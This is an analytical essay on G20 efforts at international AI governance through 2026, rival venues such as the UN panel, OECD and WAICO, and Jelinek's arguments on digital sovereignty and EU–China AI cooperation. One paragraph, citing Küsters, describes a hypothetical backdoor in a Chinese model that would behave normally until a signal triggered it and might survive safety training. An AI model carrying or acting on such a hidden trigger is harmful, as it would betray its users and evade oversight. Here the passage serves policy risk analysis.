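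In their Riyadh declaration of November 2020, the G20 leaders promised to continue discussing AI among governments and other stakeholders, and acknowledged a collection of national policy examples (summarised by Raina and Batra, 2024, in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*). The promise of discussion slightly resembles the CFGAI, but the leaders were probably repeating their ministers. The Saudi presidency had already held such a discussion on 1 June, and digital ministers called for more in July. Both came before the brief was finished, since it cites web pages that Jelinek and colleagues consulted in August.

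At New Delhi in 2023, G20 leaders came closer to the brief's subject when they pledged to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto, for which Raina and Batra prepared their report, then checked what each of 20 members did between September 2023 and October 2024. All 20 received +1 on a scale from −1 (no compliance) to +1 (full compliance).

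This result is weaker than it sounds, because a member needed only to take some action to promote cooperation and some action to further discussion of governance, and verbal support could count. Argentina's evidence included a seminar on web accessibility and AI, a regional conference and a UN resolution that the General Assembly adopted by consensus. The score shows that G20 members took part in international talks about AI, but not that they coordinated with one another or that the G20 pledge caused anything they did.

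South Africa went further in 2025 and set up a task force on AI. In a G20 chair's statement, *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025), the task force welcomed a UNESCO facility to help governments write AI policies. It also acknowledged an "AI for Africa Initiative", a voluntary platform for cooperation between the G20 and the African Union on computing power, training and data. It affirmed that each jurisdiction is entitled to regulate AI for itself and encouraged members to contribute to international discussion. South Africa created some lasting arrangements, but the job of advising governments went to UNESCO, which has permanent staff, and the G20 gained no standing body.

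Turobov (2025), in *The G20's quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race*, reads this record as evidence that the G20 has deliberately protected AI governance from its members' other disputes. Turobov analysed 71 official G20 documents from China's presidency in 2016 to Brazil's in 2024 and found that they never discuss AI governance in the language of competition, race or rivalry. Each presidency kept a cooperative tone and added new topics, such as workers' rights under Italy, tourism and disaster response under Indonesia, and bias in hiring under Brazil. Turobov also notes a large omission, since the documents hardly cover who owns AI systems, who profits from them and how concentrated the market is.

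The documents are weak evidence of cooperation, however. Every member must accept a G20 declaration, so American and Chinese diplomats would strike out any sentence that cast their country as a rival. The same governments were restricting chip exports and subsidising their industries during those years. Turobov acknowledges that practical collaboration may be limited, but argues that the shared language still gives governments something to build on when tensions ease. His argument is plausible but so far unproven.

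### The American presidency of 2026

The argument that the G20 includes all the rivals had already weakened by the time the United States took over the presidency. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, and President Trump then said that South Africa would not be invited to the next one, so the host can apparently exclude members, at least for a year.

On 1 and 2 September 2026 the US Department of Commerce and the White House science office hosted G20 ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US wanted members to create no new institutions for governing AI, a request that bears directly on the CCGAI. Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety. According to *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20* (IANS, 2026), US officials also warned against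 requiring approval before companies release AI products, which they called an "FDA for AI" after the American drug regulator.

The ministers reached consensus on a statement covering AI, research, intellectual property, workforce development and supply chains, according to *G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology* (2026). RYT9's *G20 agrees on principles to promote AI innovation* (2026), a Thai news report, adds that the statement warns against overly strict rules for new technologies. China agreed to the statement too, but Yicai's *G20 innovation ministers meet in North Carolina* (2026) reports that China's vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, used the meeting to support the United Nations as the main channel for setting standards. The presence of the United States and China is the best argument for using the G20, but the United States wanted no new institution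 anywhere and China wanted the work done in the UN.

The Chapel Hill meeting also bore out the warning by Jelinek and colleagues that companies would resist a committee to protect their informal access. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia attended in person, Elon Musk spoke by video, and the host government opposed new institutions on the companies' behalf. TVBS's *US urges G20 countries to intervene less in AI* (2026), which draws on Reuters, observes that the American aims broadly matched those of the largest AI companies.

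G20 leaders will meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, with AI among the themes. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported in July that the United States had removed much of the substance from the agenda. If Trump and Xi meet there, it would support one part of the case for the G20, that rivals can use its summits to talk even when the formal agenda is thin. Volkov (2026), in *G20 summit in Florida*, reports that Russia is sending its foreign minister instead of its president.

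### Britain's plan for 2027

Britain takes over the presidency next, with very different aims. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

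The compact's disclosure section would fill a gap in the 2020 proposal, whose observatory depends on voluntary reports. But the compact is a plan for commitments, and the announcement does not include a committee to oversee them. Unless members also agree on who receives the reports and checks compliance, the next presidency could drop the matter. Britain also needs the consent of the United States, which asked the G20 barely a year earlier not to build new institutions for AI.

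### The rival venues

Other venues have taken up parts of the work. On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on its governance. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and governments discussed it at the first dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to *Solutions for frontier AI safety*. GPAI merged its work with the OECD's in 2024. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely seat.

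| Venue | Who takes part | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Leaders adopt non-binding declarations by consensus |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Assesses evidence without prescribing policy |
| UN dialogue | All UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society | Holds yearly discussions, without binding decisions |
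| OECD with the GPAI | 44 countries at the 2024 merger, including India but not China | Issues recommendations, compares policies and runs expert projects |
| WAICO, as China proposed it | Countries that choose to join | Helps members align AI strategies, rules and technical standards |

None of these bodies can compel a government to regulate AI. The UN has the widest membership, the OECD has the most experience in comparing policies, and WAICO may appeal to countries that feel ignored by both Washington and Brussels. But WAICO would have trouble coordinating the whole field, because the United States is very unlikely to accept a Chinese-led body in that role.

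Bodies outside the G20 therefore perform several of the CCGAI's functions. The UN panel gathers evidence on AI's capabilities and risks, and the OECD tracks national policies. UNESCO's new facility resembles the help desk. The UN dialogue is close to the CFGAI, with the advantage that every country can attend.

The main thing still missing is coordination. No body has a mandate from the leading AI powers to divide the work among these organisations. Except in trade disputes, governments whose AI rules clash have no common procedure for resolving the conflict, and nobody regularly measures whether the whole arrangement is reducing risk. Think tanks were still asking for something like this five years after the brief. T20 South Africa's *Transparency for Trust*, written for the 2025 presidency, proposes an independent international body, modelled on the UN's climate panel, to monitor AI governance.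 Security is another gap, because the UN's AI panel and dialogue cover only non-military AI, while Jelinek and colleagues also wanted their committee to discuss offensive cyber technology.

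## Digital sovereignty and AI cooperation between China and Europe

Digital sovereignty, a state's ability to make its own choices about digital technology, data and rules, was the first theme on the proposed committee's agenda. Jelinek later wrote an 86-page book about it. *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (Jelinek, 2023) looks back to the age of telephone monopolies and warns that governments may be about to divide the digital economy in much the same way.

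According to *Unthinking Digital Sovereignty* (2025), an article in the journal *Policy & Internet*, digital sovereignty grew within a decade from a vague idea among a few policymakers and activists into a worldwide political slogan. Jelinek treats it as more than a slogan, grounding it in the UN Charter's principle of self-determination. He adds that a country needs its own engineers, technical standards and companies as well as laws.

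### From telephone monopolies to the return of sovereignty

*From Past to Future*, Jelinek's blog post for the Hertie School, summarises the history behind the book. For much of the 20th century, a single organisation ran each country's post, telegraph and telephones. Governments believed that only a monopoly could earn back the cost of a national network. Officials set the prices, and expensive long-distance calls paid for cheap local ones. Five large operators, in the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Japan, were safe from competition at home and sold their technology to countries that had adopted the same model.

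On this account, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) supported the system from 1865 to the 1980s. Poorer countries suffered most because they had too few profitable long-distance calls to pay for an industry of their own, and the ITU did not help them bargain for technology. This account oversimplifies the history a little, since the ITU began as a telegraph union 11 years before the first telephone patent, and the American operator, AT&T, was a private company.

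Liberalisation came in stages. The US government took action against AT&T in 1974, Britain and Japan broke up their monopolies in the mid-1980s, and the EU ended its last monopolies in 1998. Jelinek stresses that telecoms markets did not open by themselves. The US government put trade pressure on Japan, for example, and used its influence over how the internet was run to help American companies expand abroad.

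China had fewer than two million telephones in 1978. Jelinek attributes its later rise in telecommunications to state strategy. The state paid for research and let in foreign suppliers on condition that they handed over technology, formed joint ventures and built factories in China. It also had Chinese manufacturers, including Huawei and ZTE, compete hard with foreign companies and with one another. By the time mobile networks moved from 3G to 4G, he writes, China had overtaken the West.

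Jelinek, who has worked for Huawei and ZTE, gives too little weight to the disputed parts of this story. He mentions accusations of copying in a single sentence and calls the state's strategy more important. Cisco, which he names among the companies that followed Siemens and Alcatel into China, sued Huawei in 2003 for copying its router software and dropped the case the next year after Huawei agreed to change its products. He also leaves out the state bank credit that helped Huawei and ZTE sell equipment abroad. His main point may still hold, because many countries have subsidised and copied without producing a company like Huawei. But Western governments restrict Chinese technology partly because they think China competed unfairly, and his summary does little to help readers judge that complaint.

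Governments are reasserting sovereignty, this time across the whole digital economy. Jelinek considers the wish for control legitimate, because digital markets are concentrated, the risks to privacy and security are real, and for decades global markets had limited what governments could do. He objects to pursuing it through protectionism and coercion. The United States restricts Chinese technology, so China works harder at self-reliance. Europe worries about depending on China, while Washington sees Europe's privacy rules as an attack on American companies.

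Jelinek doesn't define the "trap" in his summary, but it seems to be a spiral in which each government protects itself for understandable reasons, the others respond, and all end up with smaller markets and fewer partners. Poorer countries again depend on systems that others control. *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* (Jani, 2026) describes a different trap in Kenya, where projects meant to strengthen national control still rely on foreign infrastructure, money and expertise, and can make the country more dependent.

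Jelinek proposes thorough reform of multilateral institutions and a fairer partnership with poorer countries, instead of bilateral deals and small alliances. In his summary, he names no particular reform, not even the G20 committee he had proposed three years before the book. The history he recounts also counts against this remedy, because the ITU, a multilateral institution, helped keep markets closed. The book seems to have no published reviews, so few others have tested its argument.

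### Is AI like the telephone?

AI resembles the old telephone business in some ways. The most capable systems cost so much to build that only a few companies can do it, and most countries have to buy from them. European companies' share of Europe's cloud computing market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and then stagnated, according to *Europe's AI 'awakening moment'* (2026), an opinion piece by Fudan University scholars Yao Xu and Huang Kaiyue in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

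But a government could license one operator to run a telephone network's cables and exchanges, whereas an AI model is a file, which some developers publish for anyone to download and run. The Chinese company Moonshot released the largest of these "open-weight" models, Kimi K3, in July 2026. A country without an AI laboratory can use such a model, while a country without a telephone industry had to buy equipment from abroad. The telephone comparison works better for the chips and data centres that AI runs on, because these are also physical equipment.

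Cooperation on AI is also harder because AI systems in China and Europe can work without being connected, so governments lose less by going separate ways than they would have with telephones. Even protected telephone monopolies had to agree on how to connect their networks, because callers in Paris wanted to reach Tokyo. Jelinek also notes that governments once intervened for economic growth but now do so mainly because of rivalry and security. Governments gave up their telephone monopolies partly because they expected competition to make them richer, and that argument is less likely to persuade a government that fears sabotage.

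### Converging rules and governance interoperability

In *Convergence despite differences*, an article for the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, Jelinek (2024) argued that the EU, the United States and China were converging on a risk-based approach to regulating AI, with stricter rules where AI could do more harm. The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers, from prohibited to largely unregulated. The United States relied on President Biden's executive order of October 2023. China had issued separate rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI.

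The three did not agree on what counts as a risk, so "convergence" is too strong a word. In *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026), an interview published by the Swedish institute ISDP, the French researcher Tom Abram contrasts "rule of law" with "rule by law". European rules mainly protect citizens' rights, including against the state, while Chinese rules give the state powers to protect the social and political order. For example, a chatbot that speaks frankly about the 1989 Tiananmen protests would be a risk in Beijing, while Europeans would worry more about one that avoids the subject.

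To deal with such differences, Jelinek recommends *governance interoperability*, meaning arrangements that let different national rules work together without becoming identical. He doesn't explain how this would work. The Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, is more specific in a chapter of di Carlo's *EU–China relations at a crossroads, Vol. IV* (2025), an EU-funded collection. It gives the example of a privacy scheme in which Asia-Pacific economies recognise the same certificates, so a certified company can move personal data between them without a new review each time.

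Governments could treat some AI tests the same way. If a Chinese laboratory had tested a medical AI system against requirements equivalent to Europe's, a European regulator might accept the result instead of making the developer repeat the test. But the regulator would first have to trust the laboratory, and China and Europe lack that trust. The Center also proposes a standing global council to mediate disputes and align standards, similar to the committee that Jelinek and his co-authors designed in 2020.

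In the same article, Jelinek welcomes China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which calls for AI to be safe, fair and a force for good. He presents it as a response to the exclusion of poorer countries from Western projects such as the G7's AI framework and the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Abram is less impressed. He calls it one of China's "broad shiny initiatives", with few details so far, but thinks it gives Beijing a framework for later steps. China's legislature took one such step in November 2026 by ratifying the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

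### Three expectations from 2024

Jelinek expected China to be the next major country with a dedicated AI law, probably by 2025. This was reasonable, since China's cabinet, the State Council, had announced work on such a law in 2023, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), but China did not pass one in that time. In March 2026 the legislature promised only more research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). The cabinet's plan for the year, translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), calls for speeding up "comprehensive legislation" on AI but lists no AI law among its drafts.

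By April 2025 Jelinek had changed his forecast and expected China to keep regulating one issue at a time, which it has done. A rule on labelling AI-generated content was due to take effect in September 2025, and in December the internet regulator published draft rules for AI companions, according to Chambers, a legal guide.

Jelinek was right that a new president could easily undo Biden's executive order. Donald Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025. The prediction was not difficult, since Trump had already promised to cancel the order.

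Jelinek also expected friction over the AI Act's reach abroad, especially with the United States, because the Act covers foreign systems whose output enters the EU market. The friction since then has been more about Europe's digital rules in general than about this clause. Abram describes "repeated assaults" by the US administration on the EU's data rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying important duties under the AI Act until December 2027. *Anti-scale regulations*, by Gómez-Hernández and García García, attributes the proposed delay largely to Europe's fear of falling behind, so American pressure is at most part of the explanation.

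### What Jelinek asks of Europe and China

Jelinek called for reciprocity between the United States and China on CGTN in April 2024, saying that innovation is "the only area which has no diminishing returns". He seems to mean that neither country has to lose when the other invents something. This is true of a better medicine, but less clearly true of technology that also makes an army stronger.

A year later he took China's side more openly. In a *China Daily* article, *AI reshapes race for digital sovereignty*, Jelinek (2025) calls American controls on AI exports mainly "a raw attempt to contain China". He points to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built a strong model despite limited access to advanced chips, and argues that it has encouraged Europeans to think they can catch up through better software. The European Commission evidently still thinks hardware matters. In July 2026 it invited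 bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced processors.

Jelinek hopes for a "Digital Westphalia", named after the 1648 peace treaties associated with state sovereignty. Poorer countries would pursue their own digital strategies and benefit from China's willingness to cooperate. If Chinese companies keep publishing their models, he writes, China would achieve "a more inclusive form of dominance" rather than become the next hegemon. This hope is hard to reconcile with his earlier book against technological dependence, because users can keep a model they have downloaded but still depend on the company to publish the next one.

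Jelinek also praises Huawei's latest 5G technology as a basis for AI in industry. The author note under the online version lists his posts at Taihe, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Hertie School, but not his past work for Huawei, which readers should have known about.

Jelinek asks much more of Europe than of China. He wants Europe to reduce its dependence on foreign technology, which he puts at 80%, avoid protectionism, and secure its 5G networks through international standards and transparent practices. In *Double lose for Europe* (Jelinek, 2025), an opinion piece for the European outlet Table.Media, he adds that the AI Act holds back open-source AI, and that Europe cannot skip this phase of AI and wait for the next. He mainly asks China's companies to keep their models open and its government to keep cooperating on safety. In the *Beijing Review* and *China Daily* articles, he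 never asks Beijing to limit surveillance or stop cyberattacks.

### The European case against closer ties

*AI entanglements*, a study by the Berlin institute MERICS, identified 36,951 English-language AI papers from 2017 to 2022 with authors in both Europe and China. In 16,386 of them, the Chinese partners included institutions controlled by the military or closely tied to it. One researcher at the German military's university in Munich worked with a Chinese military university on extracting data from satellite and aerial images, a step towards automated targeting. Another, at the University of Huddersfield, helped develop a method for detecting "abnormal" behaviour on surveillance video. The Chinese university involved in that work ran joint laboratories with the Ministry of Public Security.

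The total overstates the danger because it counts partners rather than uses, and many of these institutions also work on medicine or the environment. But the individual cases are hard to defend, because Chinese authorities use AI to monitor and repress the Uyghurs and other minorities, and European scientists cannot control who uses the methods they publish.

In *European AI Sovereignty Instead of Chinese Models*, Küsters, of the German think tank cep, warns that a developer could hide a backdoor in a Chinese model, so that it works normally for years and then misbehaves when it receives a signal, perhaps during a crisis over Taiwan. Safety training may not remove such a backdoor. Küsters also cites evidence that DeepSeek's model censored politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases, and recommends European models such as those from the French company Mistral.

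Yao and Huang reply that a downloaded model runs on European hardware under European law, and that no one abroad can switch it off. They are right that it can't be switched off from abroad, but this does not answer Küsters, because a hidden backdoor would be downloaded with the model. Küsters shows that such backdoors are possible but does not show that any Chinese company has planted one. American models could contain them too. A hospital or power company has good reason to avoid a model it cannot check, while a shop that uses one to write product descriptions faces much less risk.

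Dependence on hardware has already caused damage. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a chipmaker with a Chinese owner, and China responded by blocking shipments of its chips. According to *Shepherded by Brussels, Europe awakens to Chinese technology* (Arcesati, 2026), companies from Volkswagen to Bosch cut or suspended production. The critics can cite this as proof that Europe relies too much on China, but Jelinek could equally cite it as an example of his trap, because each government acted to protect itself and European factories suffered as a result.

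Critics can also point out that Jelinek published in *Beijing Review*, CGTN and *China Daily*, all state media, while working for a Beijing think tank. These outlets have no reason to print a foreign author's criticism of Chinese surveillance, so its absence there proves little about his views. However, his summary of the book for the Hertie School also leaves out surveillance and censorship, and no Chinese editor controlled that text. His support for open-source AI seems to be his own view, since he repeated it in Table.Media after Chinese authorities had closed Taihe.

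### Limited cooperation

Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS discusses Chinese cyberattacks and human rights abuses at length in her chapter in di Carlo's collection, but she still recommends talking to China about a few low-risk topics, such as preparing for AI emergencies, methods of testing models, and keeping terrorists from using AI to build weapons of mass destruction. She would rely mainly on scientists and other experts because she considers a major agreement between the two governments out of reach. Even joint safety tests could reveal a model's weak points or pass on knowledge of military value, so the experts would have to choose carefully what to share.

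Abram would go a little further and learn from China's early rules on labelling deepfakes and its registers of algorithms. The registers are a less comfortable model because they cover systems that could shape public opinion, so they also help the state control information. Writing in China Daily, a University of Innsbruck law professor wants shared rules only for systemic risks and would allow for different values elsewhere. MERICS also opposes a general break with China in AI research, partly because papers with Chinese co-authors are cited more often than European papers as a whole.

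These proposals are compatible with Jelinek's call for interoperability but much narrower. Jelinek wants to reduce the differences between whole systems of rules, while Arcesati and Abram accept that most of the differences will remain and look for dangers that both sides would rather avoid.

### Europe and China in 2026

Official relations have moved away from cooperation. The EU and China discussed AI in fairly friendly terms at their first high-level digital dialogue in 2020, but at the second, in 2023, the EU stressed human rights. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act that would let it restrict products from risky suppliers. In April the EU announced that it was excluding Chinese institutions from AI and other core areas of Horizon Europe, its €95.5 billion research programme, according to Caixin's *EU Shuts China Out of Science Projects* (2026).

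In its June 2026 strategy, the Commission states that technological sovereignty "does not mean isolation, protectionism, or tech decoupling" (quoted in cep's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package*), a position close to Jelinek's own. But Europe now worries about American technology as well. The EU's five largest cloud providers are all American, so new rules on cloud services may affect American companies more than Chinese ones. This fits poorly with Jelinek's division between the West and China, though Arcesati expects Europe's distrust of Chinese technology to outlast its disputes with the United States.

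The details of the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed in the same month, will show how far Europe is moving in the direction Jelinek warned about. Yao and Huang report that, at the higher security levels, the draft's criteria include a supplier's ownership and even its employees' nationality. Under such rules, a foreign company could lose a contract despite meeting every technical requirement.
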